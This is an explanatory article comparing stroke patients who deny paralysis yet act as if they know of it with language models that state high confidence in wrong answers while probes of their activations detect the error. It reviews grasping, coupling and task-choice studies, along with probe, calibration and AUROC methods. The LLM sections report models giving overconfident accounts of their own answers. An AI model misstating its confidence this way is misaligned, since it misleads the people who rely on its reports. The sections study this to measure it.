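# Implicit knowledge of a denied deficit in stroke patients and in language models

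## What does it mean to know about a deficit while denying it?

Anosognosia for hemiplegia (AHP) is a failure to acknowledge paralysis of one side of the body after brain damage, most often the left side after a stroke. Some people with AHP deny the paralysis yet behave as if they had registered it. Similarly, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can state high confidence in a wrong answer while its internal activity indicates that the answer is probably wrong. Covert knowledge is information that affects a person's responses although the person cannot report it, and whether the term fits either case depends on the evidence.

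CB, a 72-year-old man in an Italian rehabilitation unit, could not move his left arm almost four months after a stroke. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011) showed him a tea tray with six glasses on it and asked how many hands he would use to lift it and hold it level. He said two. A person lifting a tray with both hands holds the right end with the right hand, but CB's right hand went, on average, to a point 33.6% of the way along the 46 cm tray from its right edge, closer to the middle than to the edge. This only suggests that he implicitly knew about his paralysis, because across five objects the difference between CB and the deniers who showed no such shift was marginal (p = 0.067).

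A language model can get a mathematics problem wrong and say it is confident in its answer, while a probe indicates an error. The probe is a small classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports this combination in models that solved competition problems step by step and stated their confidence on a five-point scale. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the stated confidence was 4 or more while the probe put the chance of an error above one half.

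### How examiners establish denial

The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) quotes his description of two patients with left-sided paralysis who "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of it. Some doubt about whether such patients are truly unaware has remained. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025), Babinski considered whether the patients were pretending and concluded that they were not. Langer and Bogousslavsky also point out that unawareness and denial can occur separately. Some patients show awareness of a limitation that they fail to acknowledge in an interview, while others admit the paralysis but fail to see what it means for daily life. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia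 for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes people who declare that they can raise the arm, walk or climb stairs, and some who claim to have just made a movement that never happened. The same patient may answer sensibly and then deny everything a few moments later.

Given all this, a clinician needs a fixed procedure. The usual one is a structured interview that moves from general questions to specific ones. Bisiach and colleagues published the standard scoring in 1986:

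| Score | What the patient does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions the paralysis in reply to a general question about complaints |
| 1 | Mentions it only when the examiner asks about the strength of the limbs |
| 2 | Acknowledges it only after the examiner has demonstrated it |
| 3 | Never acknowledges it |

Berti and colleagues added a confrontation in 1996. If the patient says the left arm works, the examiner asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand with it, and then to say whether the touch took place. Moro and colleagues scored this version from 0 to 2, and counted a score of 1 or 2 as AHP. A patient scores 1 for denying the paralysis but admitting having missed the hand, and 2 for denying both. In a longer interview, CB scored 7 out of 9 on the questions about his arm, where 9 is the least aware, so his denial was not quite complete.

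Interviews can misclassify patients in both directions. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who are asked the same questions several times may learn the expected answers, which hides real cases of unawareness. An aware patient may also fail to mention the paralysis because pain matters more that day, and then receive a score that suggests unawareness.

The Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATAm), which Della Sala and colleagues published in 2009, avoids spoken answers. The patient looks at drawings of everyday actions, eight that take two hands and four that take two legs, and marks how much trouble each would cause, from 0 for no problem to 3 for a severe problem. A carer rates the patient on the same actions, and the examiner subtracts the patient's total from the carer's. On the eight arm items, a carer might give the maximum of 24 and the patient 4. The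 difference is 20, and any difference above 16 counts as severe anosognosia. A difference of 8.1 to 16 is moderate. The mild band begins at 3.8 in Beccherle and colleagues' table and at 3.3 in *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage*, so a borderline patient could be classified differently depending on which cutoff is used. The examiner uses extra items, such as one-handed actions and impossible ones, to identify people who mark the scale at random.

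The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the accuracy of the carer's rating. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT*, which used a related questionnaire, had the experimenter rate the patients because relatives may be emotionally affected and may not know what the patient can do.

Both the interview and the VATAm measure explicit awareness, which is what a person says (or marks on a scale) about the deficit when asked. Implicit awareness is behaviour, such as CB's grip, that fits the deficit even though the person denies it. In emergent awareness, a patient who denies the paralysis admits it on preparing, attempting or failing an action. This is a change in what the patient reports, so it can be explained without hidden knowledge.

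### How common it is

Reviews give such different rates that a single percentage would be misleading. Beccherle and colleagues give a range of 15% to 54.1%. Simioni and colleagues give 13% to 58% after damage to the right side of the brain and 3.6% to 50% after damage to the left. *The neurological implications of metacognition* puts the figure at 10–18% of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side.

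Much of the spread in reported rates comes from researchers using different cutoffs for anosognosia. A patient who doesn't mention the paralysis unprompted but admits it at the first direct question scores 1 on the Bisiach scale, and some studies count that score as anosognosia. Simioni and colleagues report that the range drops to between 10% and about 32% when studies exclude these patients.

Reported rates also depend on when patients are assessed, because many recover awareness within three months. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) cites a fall from 44% to 20% as time passes after the injury. A rehabilitation ward will therefore see fewer cases than an emergency ward. Timing does not explain all the variation, since studies in acute hospitals alone still range from 8% to 34%.

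Estimates also depend on language, because damage to the left hemisphere often impairs it and patients who cannot follow an interview are left out of the count. Simioni and colleagues describe a study by Cocchini and colleagues of 42 patients with left-sided damage. The interview could be used with only 20 of them and detected anosognosia in 2 (10%). The VATAm could be used with 30 and detected it in 12 (40%). The choice of test may therefore partly explain the old belief that AHP is a right-hemisphere disorder. The reviews suggest that, by the stricter criterion, between a tenth and a third of patients with right-sided damage have AHP.

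### From a second channel to hidden knowledge

Researchers cannot observe hidden knowledge directly, so they infer it from a mismatch. The person denies having a deficit, but something else, such as their grip, choices, reaction time or sweating, still responds to the deficit. Researchers then compare this response with that of people who lack the knowledge in question.

The comparison carries most of the weight. A response in the second channel supports hidden knowledge only so far as it is more likely with the knowledge than without it, that is, so far as

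P(response | knowledge) / P(response | no knowledge)

exceeds 1. For the tray, patients who are paralysed and fully aware of it help with the top of the fraction: they show how a person grips who knows that one arm must do the work. The bottom is harder. Healthy people who lift with two hands give a rough idea, but they differ from a stroke patient in many other ways, and no clinic has a ward of paralysed patients who certainly lack all knowledge of the paralysis. Researchers have to approximate such a group, and a sceptic can usually find some feature that the approximation leaves out. A long object might draw the hand leftward, for instance, whatever the patient knows about the arm.

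The report can also mislead because a yes-or-no question is coarse. A patient who half suspects that something is wrong may still answer "yes, I can move it", while a measurement in millimetres picks up the doubt. In that case the report and the measurement carry the same information and differ only in their level of detail.

For a language model, the report is the confidence it states, and the second channel is its internal activity, read through a probe. The comparison is usually another classifier that is given only the text. Long or oddly worded questions tend to be hard, so without this comparison, a probe could score well just by detecting length and wording. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that receives the word statistics and length of the question and the answer. Yuan and colleagues add a control for difficulty by having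 a model attempt the same problem five times and comparing the probe's scores for its right and wrong attempts.

The two cases differ in a way that no control removes. What CB did with his hand was his own behavior, so whatever guided it was already affecting how he acted. A probe is the researchers' tool, and it can show that information about an error is present in the model's activity even if the model makes no use of it.

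### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running sum, called the residual stream, and the model uses the final sum to compute a probability for every possible next token. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the open models in Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

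A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results. With **h** for the activations at one layer, the formula is

p(correct) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

where **w** holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. To find the weights, researchers have the model answer many questions, grade the answers, and fit the probe to the stored activations. The model itself stays as it was. They then test the probe on answers that played no part in the fitting. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses 1,800 examples for each subject area, with 60% for fitting and 40% for testing.

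Goel and colleagues use a simple linear probe. They argue that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by fitting complicated boundaries that match nothing recognisable in the model. A linear probe works only if the property already lies along a single direction in the activations.

What a probe detects depends on the labels used to train it. Goel and colleagues train theirs to distinguish arithmetic with a planted mistake from arithmetic without one, not to detect whether the final answer is wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) use a graded label, the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model gets right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fits two probes to the same activations, one for correctness and one for the confidence that the model goes on to state.

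Token log-probability is an easier signal to obtain because it needs neither a probe nor a question to the model. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token it produced, and researchers usually average it over the answer. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, their natural logarithms are −0.11 and −0.69 and the average is −0.40. Values closer to zero mean that the wording was more expected, but not necessarily that the claim is more credible, since a true answer with several equally good wordings can get a low probability for any one of them.

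Verbal confidence is whatever words or number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Kale asks for it once before the model answers and once after. Miao and Ungar compare a prompt that asks only for confidence with one that asks for both an answer and a confidence rating.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Miao and Ungar imagine a model that reports 95% confidence to a doctor for a kind of diagnosis it gets right 40% of the time, a gap of 55 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of such gaps. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's size. The VATAm similarly compares a self-rating with an outside standard.

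AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else. It is the chance that a signal scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here are six invented answers, three right and three wrong:

| Answer | Outcome | Verbal confidence | Probe's p(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 95% | 0.90 |
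| B | Right | 95% | 0.80 |
| C | Right | 90% | 0.40 |
| D | Wrong | 95% | 0.60 |
| E | Wrong | 90% | 0.30 |
| F | Wrong | 90% | 0.10 |

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probe scores the right answer higher in every pair except C against D, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Verbal confidence is higher for the right answer in four pairs, tied in four and lower in one. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (4 + 2)/9, or 0.67.

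The model's stated confidences are also badly calibrated. Two of the three answers at 95% are right, and one of the three at 90%, so the ECE is 42.5 points. Subtracting 40 points from every stated confidence lowers the ECE to about 14 but leaves the AUROC at 0.67, because the order of the answers has not changed. Overconfidence alone is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model could state far too much confidence in every answer and still rank its answers as well as any probe could. Stronger evidence would be a probe that ranks answers it was not trained on better than both the model's stated confidence and a classifier that has only the text.

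## Do patients who deny paralysis handle objects as if one arm were useless?

CB said he would use two hands for the tea tray but reached towards its middle, as a person with one good arm would. Several research groups have looked for implicit awareness by handing objects to people with AHP and watching what they do.

Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, gave 30 people with right-hemisphere damage a series of tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. They scored how each patient approached the tasks, ignoring what the patient said, and measured explicit awareness with the VATAm questionnaire. Most of the patients with anosognosia approached the tasks as if both hands worked, but some used one hand. Moro and colleagues describe the result as a double dissociation, in which some patients denied the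 problem but acted as if they knew about it, while others acknowledged it but acted as if they did not know. Cocchini and colleagues add that feedback may affect explicit and implicit awareness differently.

Measurement error alone could explain this double dissociation, which would usually count as good evidence for two separate processes. Both tests sort patients by a cut-off, so a borderline patient could fall on one side in the questionnaire and on the other in the tasks. The tests also require different judgments, so a patient might misjudge everyday actions in general, as the questionnaire describes them, and still see how to manage the object on the table. Moro and colleagues tried to remove this second problem by recording both what a patient said about an object and what the patient did with it.

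### Where the hand goes

None of the study's twelve patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia (AHP), including CB, could move the affected arm. The patients worked with five objects weighing 0.75 to 1.2 kg: a saucepan (24 cm long), a basin (31 cm), the tea tray (46 cm), an umbrella (96 cm) and a wooden rod (130 cm).

As with CB's tray, the examiner first asked how many hands the patient would use. If the patient said two, the examiner demonstrated a two-handed lift, and then the patient tried. The examiner presented each object four times, in random order. The researchers measured the distance from the patient's thumb to the object's right edge and divided it by the object's length, so a grasp at the right edge scored 0% and a grasp at the centre scored 50%. They took an average above 25% as a sign of implicit awareness. The demonstration made the test stricter, because a patient who just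 copied the examiner would have reached for the edge.

All twelve patients said they would use two hands. Five averaged more than 25%. Two, NC and AG, took every object by its extreme right end, although both began to admit the paralysis when they attempted other two-handed actions. The remaining five fell in between, and their grip moved towards the centre mainly for the rod and the umbrella. Moro and colleagues suggest that the length of these two objects drew the patients' attention to the left.

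The same could be true of the five patients who passed the cut-off. The published figures allow a rough check, which is to average the two long objects separately from the three shorter ones:

| Patient | Unaware answers about the arm (of 9) | Rod and umbrella | Basin, tray and saucepan | All five objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG | 5 | 37.5% | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| TD | 0 | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
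| DG | 8 | 40.3% | 19.9% | 28.1% |
| CF | 6 | 40.2% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| CB | 7 | 25.7% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| GH | 5 | 48.8% | 0% | 19.5% |
| MD | 7 | 38.5% | 3.7% | 17.6% |
| SA | 7 | 33.9% | 4.2% | 16.0% |
| SG | 4 | 16.8% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| PS | 0 | 22.5% | 0% | 9.0% |
| AG | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NC | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The long objects do not separate the patients well. GH grasped them almost at the centre, and MD and SA also came closer to it than CB did. On the three shorter objects, however, the five patients who passed the cut-off averaged between 18% and 42%, and the other seven between 0% and 6%. Length may explain the in-between patients, but it does not explain why the top five differ from the rest. The 25% cut-off does look arbitrary, since only FG and TD would pass it on the shorter objects alone.

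CB passed by less than a fifth of a percentage point, with an average of 25.18%, and he exceeded 25% on only two of the five objects. To test each patient individually, Moro and colleagues used a version of the t-test made for comparing one person with a small group:

t = (x − m) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

Here x is the patient's average, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n people in the comparison group. The seven patients below the cut-off have a mean of 10.3% and a standard deviation of 8.0, so CB's t is 1.73. On a one-tailed test, which counts only shifts towards the centre, this gives the reported p of 0.067. The same calculation gives a p of 0.05 for CF and about 0.04 for DG and TD. On a two-tailed test, which counts shifts in either direction, only FG would reach significance. The comparison is also partly circular, because the seven patients were in the comparison group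 because they scored low on this measure.

### Which patients count as hidden knowers?

FG had the largest shift, but his score is hard to interpret. He was the only one of the twelve with damage to the left hemisphere, which normally paralyses the right arm, so he would have lifted the objects with his left hand. But Moro and colleagues report every grasp as a position of the right hand and do not explain how they scored his grasps.

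TD also passed the cut-off comfortably. In the interview, though, he showed no unawareness of his arm's paralysis and misjudged only how it affected everyday activities. Since he admitted that his arm was paralysed, implicit knowledge isn't needed to explain why he reached for the middle of the basin. His statement that he would use two hands is harder to explain.

PS scored only 1 out of 23 for unawareness across the whole interview, but he took the three shorter objects by the edge, as if both arms worked. Moro and colleagues treat him as the reverse case, with verbal awareness but no implicit awareness. But during the task he also told the examiner, for every object, that he could use both hands. This matched what he did and conflicted with his interview answers. His awareness may have varied with the question.

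That leaves CB, CF and DG as the straightforward cases. All three gave mostly unaware answers about the arm and shifted their grasp on the shorter objects by 18% to 25%.

The deniers' grasps still differed from those of patients who knew about their paralysis. Moro and colleagues gave the task to five aware patients with spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space that often follows right-hemisphere damage, to test whether neglect alone could keep the hand at the right end of an object. All five said they would use one hand, and their average grasps lay between 43% and 50%, so neglect alone does not keep the hand there. These five had milder neglect than some of the deniers. When asked to cross out 40 lines on a page, they found at least 25, while CF and NC found only 6. But the severity of neglect poorly predicted which deniers shifted their grasp. CF shifted and NC did not,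 and AG, who found 38 lines, never shifted either.

An object held in one hand 20% or 25% of the way along will tip, so it is unclear why anyone would grasp it there. These patients may have partly known about the paralysis and compromised between the edge and the centre. Or they may have changed their minds between lifts. Two lifts at the edge and two at the centre also average 25%, and the published averages do not distinguish the two patterns. A patient might also have started at the edge, felt the object tip, and moved inwards on the next attempt. Learning from a failed lift in this way would not require earlier knowledge of the paralysis.

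Such learning could have started well before the experiment. The five patients who passed the cut-off took the test a median of 105 days after their strokes (range 43 to 177), compared with 40 days (range 22 to 147) for the other seven. More time since the stroke means more practice at using one hand, and people can pick up a habit without knowing why it works. The ranges overlap a good deal, so this is only a possibility. Such a habit would still count as implicit awareness, but it would be weaker evidence of covert knowledge that the arm is paralysed.

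### Two deniers who made no allowance for the arm

In *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness* (2013), Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues looked for one-handed strategies in two patients with AHP and found none. They compared these patients with two who knew they were paralysed, two with only spatial neglect, and two with motor neglect. A person with motor neglect can move the affected arm but doesn't use it unless urged to.

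The researchers asked patients to perform 16 two-handed actions, six of which can also be done with one working hand. A patient can clap by laying the paralysed hand open on the table and striking it with the other, or open a bottle or an umbrella by gripping it between the legs. A patient can also tie a knot by laying the string on the table, or lift a two-handled tray by putting the good hand under the middle.

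The two aware patients used the one-handed version every time, while the two who denied their paralysis never did. Instead, they moved one hand through the air as if the other were clapping too, took the tray by one handle, and turned the bottle top as if the left hand were holding the bottle.

This conflicts with the grasping results less than it seems to. The researchers recorded only whether a patient used a strategy, and a patient lifting a tray with two handles either takes a handle or reaches underneath. A partial shift like CB's would probably have counted as no strategy. Chance matters too, because if 5 in every 12 deniers make some allowance for the arm, two deniers picked at random will both fail to do so about 34% of the time ((7/12)²).

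The two patients with motor neglect were not paralysed, but they also used no one-handed strategies and overrated their performance. Acting as if the left hand were helping is therefore not specific to patients who deny paralysis. It may only show that a patient has failed to register what the left hand is doing.

Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, wrongly cite this study among those in which patients who deny their deficit adopt one-handed strategies. The only patients in the study who did so were the two who knew about their paralysis.

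### When the good hand moves as if the other were moving

Researchers have disagreed about whether patients who claim to have just moved the paralysed arm try to move it. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe two opposing accounts in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Heilman proposed that the patients form no intention to move, so they expect no movement and notice nothing wrong when the arm stays still. Berti and colleagues proposed that the patients do form the intention, and that their brains predict what the movement will feel like. Normally the brain compares that prediction with feedback from the limb. They think the stroke has damaged this comparison, so the patient mistakes the prediction for a real movement.

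Recordings of muscle activity gave conflicting evidence about whether these patients try to move the affected arm. In 1994 Gold and colleagues asked a patient to squeeze with his weak hand and found no contraction in the chest muscles on either side, which suggests that he was not trying. Berti and colleagues later objected that this patient's hand was not completely paralysed. When they asked their own patient to reach with the paralysed arm, a muscle at the back of the neck on that side became active.

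Bimanual coupling is another way to test for the intention to move. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (Garbarini and Pia, 2013) reviews evidence that this interference arises mainly while the brain plans the two movements. For example, people who have lost feeling in their limbs still show it. If a patient with AHP really plans to draw circles with the paralysed hand, the lines drawn by the good hand should bulge too.

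Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues, in *'Moving' a paralysed hand* (2012), tested this with three patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia (AHP), five paralysed patients who were aware of their paralysis, two patients with motor neglect and ten healthy people. Blindfolded participants drew vertical lines on a tablet with the right hand in 12-second trials. In some trials they drew only lines, in others the researchers also asked them to draw circles with the left hand, and in a third set they only imagined drawing the circles. The researchers measured how far the right hand strayed from vertical.

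Asking for real circles made the lines more oval in the healthy group (p = 0.001) and in the patients with AHP (p = 0.004), all three of whom also showed the effect individually. The effect was absent in the aware patients (p = 0.9) and in both patients with motor neglect. Imagining the circles had no significant effect in any group, so the deniers were doing more than picturing a movement. They also rated their supposed left-hand circles 3, 4 and 4 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (very good), although that hand had not moved.

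The researchers suggest that the aware patients had stopped planning movements because their motor systems had "learned" the paralysis. Time alone cannot explain the difference between the groups, because the aware patients had lived with the paralysis for 25 to 60 days and the deniers for 28 to 62.

A similar effect appears in the timing of movements. Pia, Spinazzola and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal coupling due to illusory movements in bimanual actions*, used a board with a near, large key and a far, small key on each side. Healthy people reach the near key faster than the far one, but when they reach for one with each hand at the same moment, the hand heading for the near key slows down. In the twenty healthy participants, both hands then took about the same time (533 and 537 milliseconds).

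The researchers tested a 41-year-old man with AHP on the same board. They asked him to reach for the far key with his paralysed left hand and the near key with his right. His right hand took 1,160 milliseconds, no faster than the 1,109 milliseconds it took to reach the far key when they swapped the targets. Patients who were aware of their paralysis did not show this slowing.

Pia and colleagues repeated the experiment after the man had regained awareness of his paralysis. His left arm was still completely paralysed, but the coupling had disappeared, and he now correctly reported that his left hand had not moved. Comparing the same man at two times avoids most of the differences between patients that complicate the other studies. However, his average movement time had also fallen, from 1,043 to 913 milliseconds, so practice or general recovery may have contributed to the loss of coupling.

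### Why coupling is not hidden knowledge of paralysis

In both CB's grasp and the coupling experiments, something the patient does not report affects the good hand. CB's hand moved as if the left arm could not help with the lift, whereas in the coupling experiments the good hand behaved as if the left arm were taking part. Coupling therefore supports the view that these patients intend to move and that their denial is more than a story made up afterwards, but it does not show that any part of them has registered the paralysis.

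Coupling does not show the opposite either, because it also occurs in people who are fully aware of their situation. Franz and Ramachandran found it in 1998 in amputees who had a vivid sense of moving a missing arm. Garbarini and Pia describe another group of stroke patients, who normally acknowledge their paralysis but mistake an examiner's hand for their own when it lies beside their left arm. When that hand drew circles, the lines the patients drew with their good hands became oval. The patients said they had drawn the circles themselves, one of them explaining, "I performed the movement with the power of my thought."

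A denier could reach for the middle of a tray, as a one-handed person would, and still show coupling when asked to draw with both hands. The drawing experiment could not test this, because none of its three deniers used one-handed strategies in everyday actions. Garbarini and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with a larger group to see whether coupling depends on implicit knowledge of the paralysis. If a denier showed coupling and also adapted his grasp, that would suggest that information about the paralysis can guide how he handles an object without stopping him from trying to move the paralysed arm.

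### What the small samples allow

Five of Moro and colleagues' twelve patients (42%) passed the cut-off, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 72%. The 2013 study's result of zero out of two has an interval of 0% to 84%. The two results are compatible with each other and with almost any view of how common this behaviour is. The twelve patients also came from a single rehabilitation unit, which took three years to find them, and all were still unaware of their paralysis at least three weeks after the stroke. Patients who deny a paralysis for only the first few days may behave differently.

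Even a small study can show that denial of paralysis and one-handed behavior can occur together, since one person who sincerely denies a paralysis but reliably reaches for objects as if one arm were useless would be enough. CB, CF and DG are reasonable candidates, and more likely than not at least one of them fits that description. The evidence on why they shifted is much weaker.

More detail about each patient would help answer this question as much as more patients would. The most useful measurement would be where a patient reaches when first lifting a short object they have not handled since the stroke. A patient who reached for the middle could not have been correcting for an earlier failure with that object, but might still have a general habit of working with one hand.

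## Do patients choose tasks as if they knew about the paralysis?

Choosing an activity usually takes more thought than grasping an object, which habit can guide. In 1991 Bisiach and Geminiani remarked that some patients who deny their paralysis still avoid activities that need both hands. Langer and Bogousslavsky also describe patients who deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that require the paralysed limb.

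Avoiding two-handed tasks is, on its own, weak evidence that a patient knows about the paralysis. A hospital ward offers few such tasks, nurses do many of them for the patient, and someone who is tired or apathetic after a stroke will avoid many other activities too. Clinicians also see patients who admit the paralysis but still try to walk. A better test makes the patient choose between a one-handed and a two-handed task, so that doing nothing is not an option.

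### A bigger prize for the two-handed task

Ramachandran (1995), in *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome*, offered deniers this choice. In an example from *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Colorado, the patient could tie a shoe for, say, $5 or stack blocks for $2. According to the notes, someone who believes that both hands work should try for the larger prize, while someone who knows about the paralysis should choose the easier $2 task.

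The deniers chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials. Control patients, who had right-hemisphere strokes and neglected their left side, chose the one-handed task. The deniers failed repeatedly at the two-handed task without showing frustration. Because even these failures did not change their choices, Ramachandran concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of the paralysis.

Eighteen coin flips would produce a result this lopsided about once in 14,000 attempts, so the preference was real. But the 18 trials include repeated choices by the same people, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is among patients who deny their paralysis.

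The prizes also limit what the choice can reveal. Suppose a patient is certain of managing the blocks and privately gives the shoe a probability p of success. The shoe is then the better bet whenever

5p > 2, that is, p > 0.4

The shoe is still the better choice for a patient who thinks the left arm has only an even chance of working, so with these prizes the test detects only a strong suspicion of paralysis. A $2.20 prize for the shoe would have raised the threshold to about 0.91, and the test would have detected much milder doubt.

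Partial doubt does not easily explain why the patients failed to learn, because a few failures should have pushed p below 0.4. Poor memory for the failures might explain it. According to the lecture notes, some patients seem to notice when they fail at a movement but quickly forget it, and cannot update their long-term knowledge of the body.

In the same paper, Ramachandran ran cold water into the left ear of a patient called BM, which stimulates the balance system, and she then said that she had been paralysed continuously for several days. He described this as a "repressed" memory coming to the surface. If BM stored that memory while she was denying the paralysis, then a patient can hold the information without using it, and the choice experiment shows only that the information did not guide choices. However, BM is only one patient, and she may have worked out the answer on the spot from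 being in hospital.

### The Errand Choice Test

Cocchini and colleagues developed Ramachandran's idea into the Errand Choice Test, which has no prizes and requires no action. They gave it to 73 people after a first stroke, 30 with damage to the left hemisphere and 43 with damage to the right. All had a weak arm, and 43 of the 73 could not move it at all.

The examiner shows the patient two drawings, for example of someone combing their hair and someone folding a sheet of paper, and asks which task would be easier in the patient's current situation. In sixteen pairs, one task needs one hand and the other needs two. Two more pairs check that the patient has understood, by pairing an easy task, such as drinking from a glass, with a hard one, such as pulling up a bush by the roots. Two patients failed a check and were excluded, which left 71.

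Choosing the one-handed task does not by itself show knowledge of the paralysis, because some one-handed tasks are easier for everyone. The researchers therefore had 64 healthy people answer twice, once as themselves and once imagining that they could not move one arm. The weight of each pair is the rise in the percentage who chose the one-handed task. These are five of the sixteen:

| One-handed task | Two-handed task | Chose one-handed, as themselves | Chose one-handed, imagining paralysis | Weight |
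|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a bucket of water | Put on a T-shirt | 18% | 95% | 77 |
| Rub your nose | Clap | 53% | 98% | 45 |
| Comb your hair | Fold a sheet | 53% | 92% | 39 |
| Switch on the TV | Lift a two-handled tray | 89% | 98% | 9 |
| Put a small pan on the stove | Put a pot on the stove | 92% | 98% | 6 |

A patient's score is the total weight of the pairs in which the patient picks the one-handed task, up to a maximum of 405. Healthy people imagining paralysis averaged 389. Cocchini and colleagues treat a score below 318 as a sign of unawareness. This is a strict cut-off, although at least one healthy person imagining paralysis scored 289 and would have been classed as unaware.

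The choice between the bucket and the T-shirt strongly affects whether a patient passes. A patient who picks the T-shirt loses 77 of the 87 points they can lose without failing, so almost any other two-handed choice makes them fail. A patient who picks the bucket can choose the two-handed task in the six lowest-weighted pairs and still pass. This weighting is awkward because someone who has practised dressing with one hand but cannot walk unaided could sensibly say that the T-shirt is easier.

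The 22 patients who failed averaged 235.8, close to the 241.0 that healthy people scored when answering as themselves. The 49 who passed averaged 387.1. Cocchini and colleagues conclude that the patients who failed could judge how hard each task is in general but answered as if they could use both hands.

The gap between 235.8 and 387.1 adds no evidence, because the researchers used this score to sort the patients into the two groups. The match with the healthy group is more informative, since the patients who failed could have averaged 300 or 150. But picking at random would give an average of 202.5, which is not far from 235.8, and the individual scores plotted in the paper average only about 223. The best evidence against random picking is that 28 patients scored much the same when they retook the test one to three days later (a correlation of 0.91).

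### Does the 21% show hidden knowledge?

All 71 patients also took the VATAm, the questionnaire that compares a patient's ratings of everyday actions with a carer's. The two tests disagreed for 19 of them:

| | Failed the choice test | Passed the choice test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware on the questionnaire | 18 | 15 |
| Aware on the questionnaire | 4 | 34 |

The 15 patients in the top right, 21% of the total, seem to have implicit knowledge of their paralysis. They underrated their difficulties when asked directly but chose tasks much as someone aware of the paralysis would.

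Different cut-offs could account for most of the 15 patients whom only the questionnaire classed as unaware. The questionnaire classed 33 patients as unaware and the choice test classed 22, so even if both tests had ranked the patients in the same order, 11 would have been unaware on the questionnaire alone. Measurement error could account for the other four, and for the four patients (6%) who failed only the choice test.

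Mild cases cannot explain the whole group, though. By the questionnaire's standard, at most eight of the patients compared were mild cases, so at least seven of the 15 had moderate or severe anosognosia. Luck is not a good explanation either. If the scores of healthy people answering as themselves follow a bell curve, about 11% of them would pass the choice test. At that rate, about four of the 33 patients who were unaware on the questionnaire would have passed without allowing for the arm. But 15 passed, so most of them probably took the arm into account.

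But this need not have been hidden knowledge, because the questionnaire score depends on how much difficulty a patient admits, and the choice score only on which task the patient finds harder. A patient might rate all eight two-handed actions on the questionnaire as 1, a slight problem, where the carer rates each as 3. The difference is 16, at the top of the moderate band. If the same patient sees no problem with one-handed tasks, the one-handed task will seem easier in every pair and the patient will score a perfect 405. This patient has openly admitted some difficulty but understated it. Calibration and AUROC differ in the same way in a language model, since calibration depends on how confident the model is and AUROC only on how its confidence ranks the answers.

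The severity of the paralysis also varied. Thirty of the 73 patients could still move the affected arm a little, and these patients and their carers could reasonably disagree about how much trouble it caused.

So the 21% is better evidence of partial awareness than of hidden knowledge. A patient who rated every two-handed action as no problem and still scored close to 405 would be a much stronger candidate for hidden knowledge.

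The four patients who failed only the choice test had rated their difficulties about as severely as their carers did, or more severely, but they still tended to pick the two-handed tasks as easier. Cocchini and colleagues worry that such patients may be especially prone to risky behaviour, because they acknowledge the impairment but do not allow for it when judging a task.

### Dangerous actions

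If some deniers secretly know about the paralysis, they might be most careful where a mistake could hurt them. Cocchini and colleagues cite *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia* (D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2017) for the claim that deniers refrain from dangerous activities, but the study does not show this. The patients rated how well they could do each action and then attempted it, and staff stopped them before they could be injured.

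D'Imperio and colleagues tested eight patients who denied their paralysis and eight who were aware of it. The researchers chose 20 actions that are impossible for someone paralysed on one side and matched each dangerous action with a safer one. For example, they paired moving a large full pan off the stove with lifting a tray of glasses. Patients rated their ability from 0 (impossible) to 10 (no difficulty) in an interview, just before the attempt, during it and after failing.

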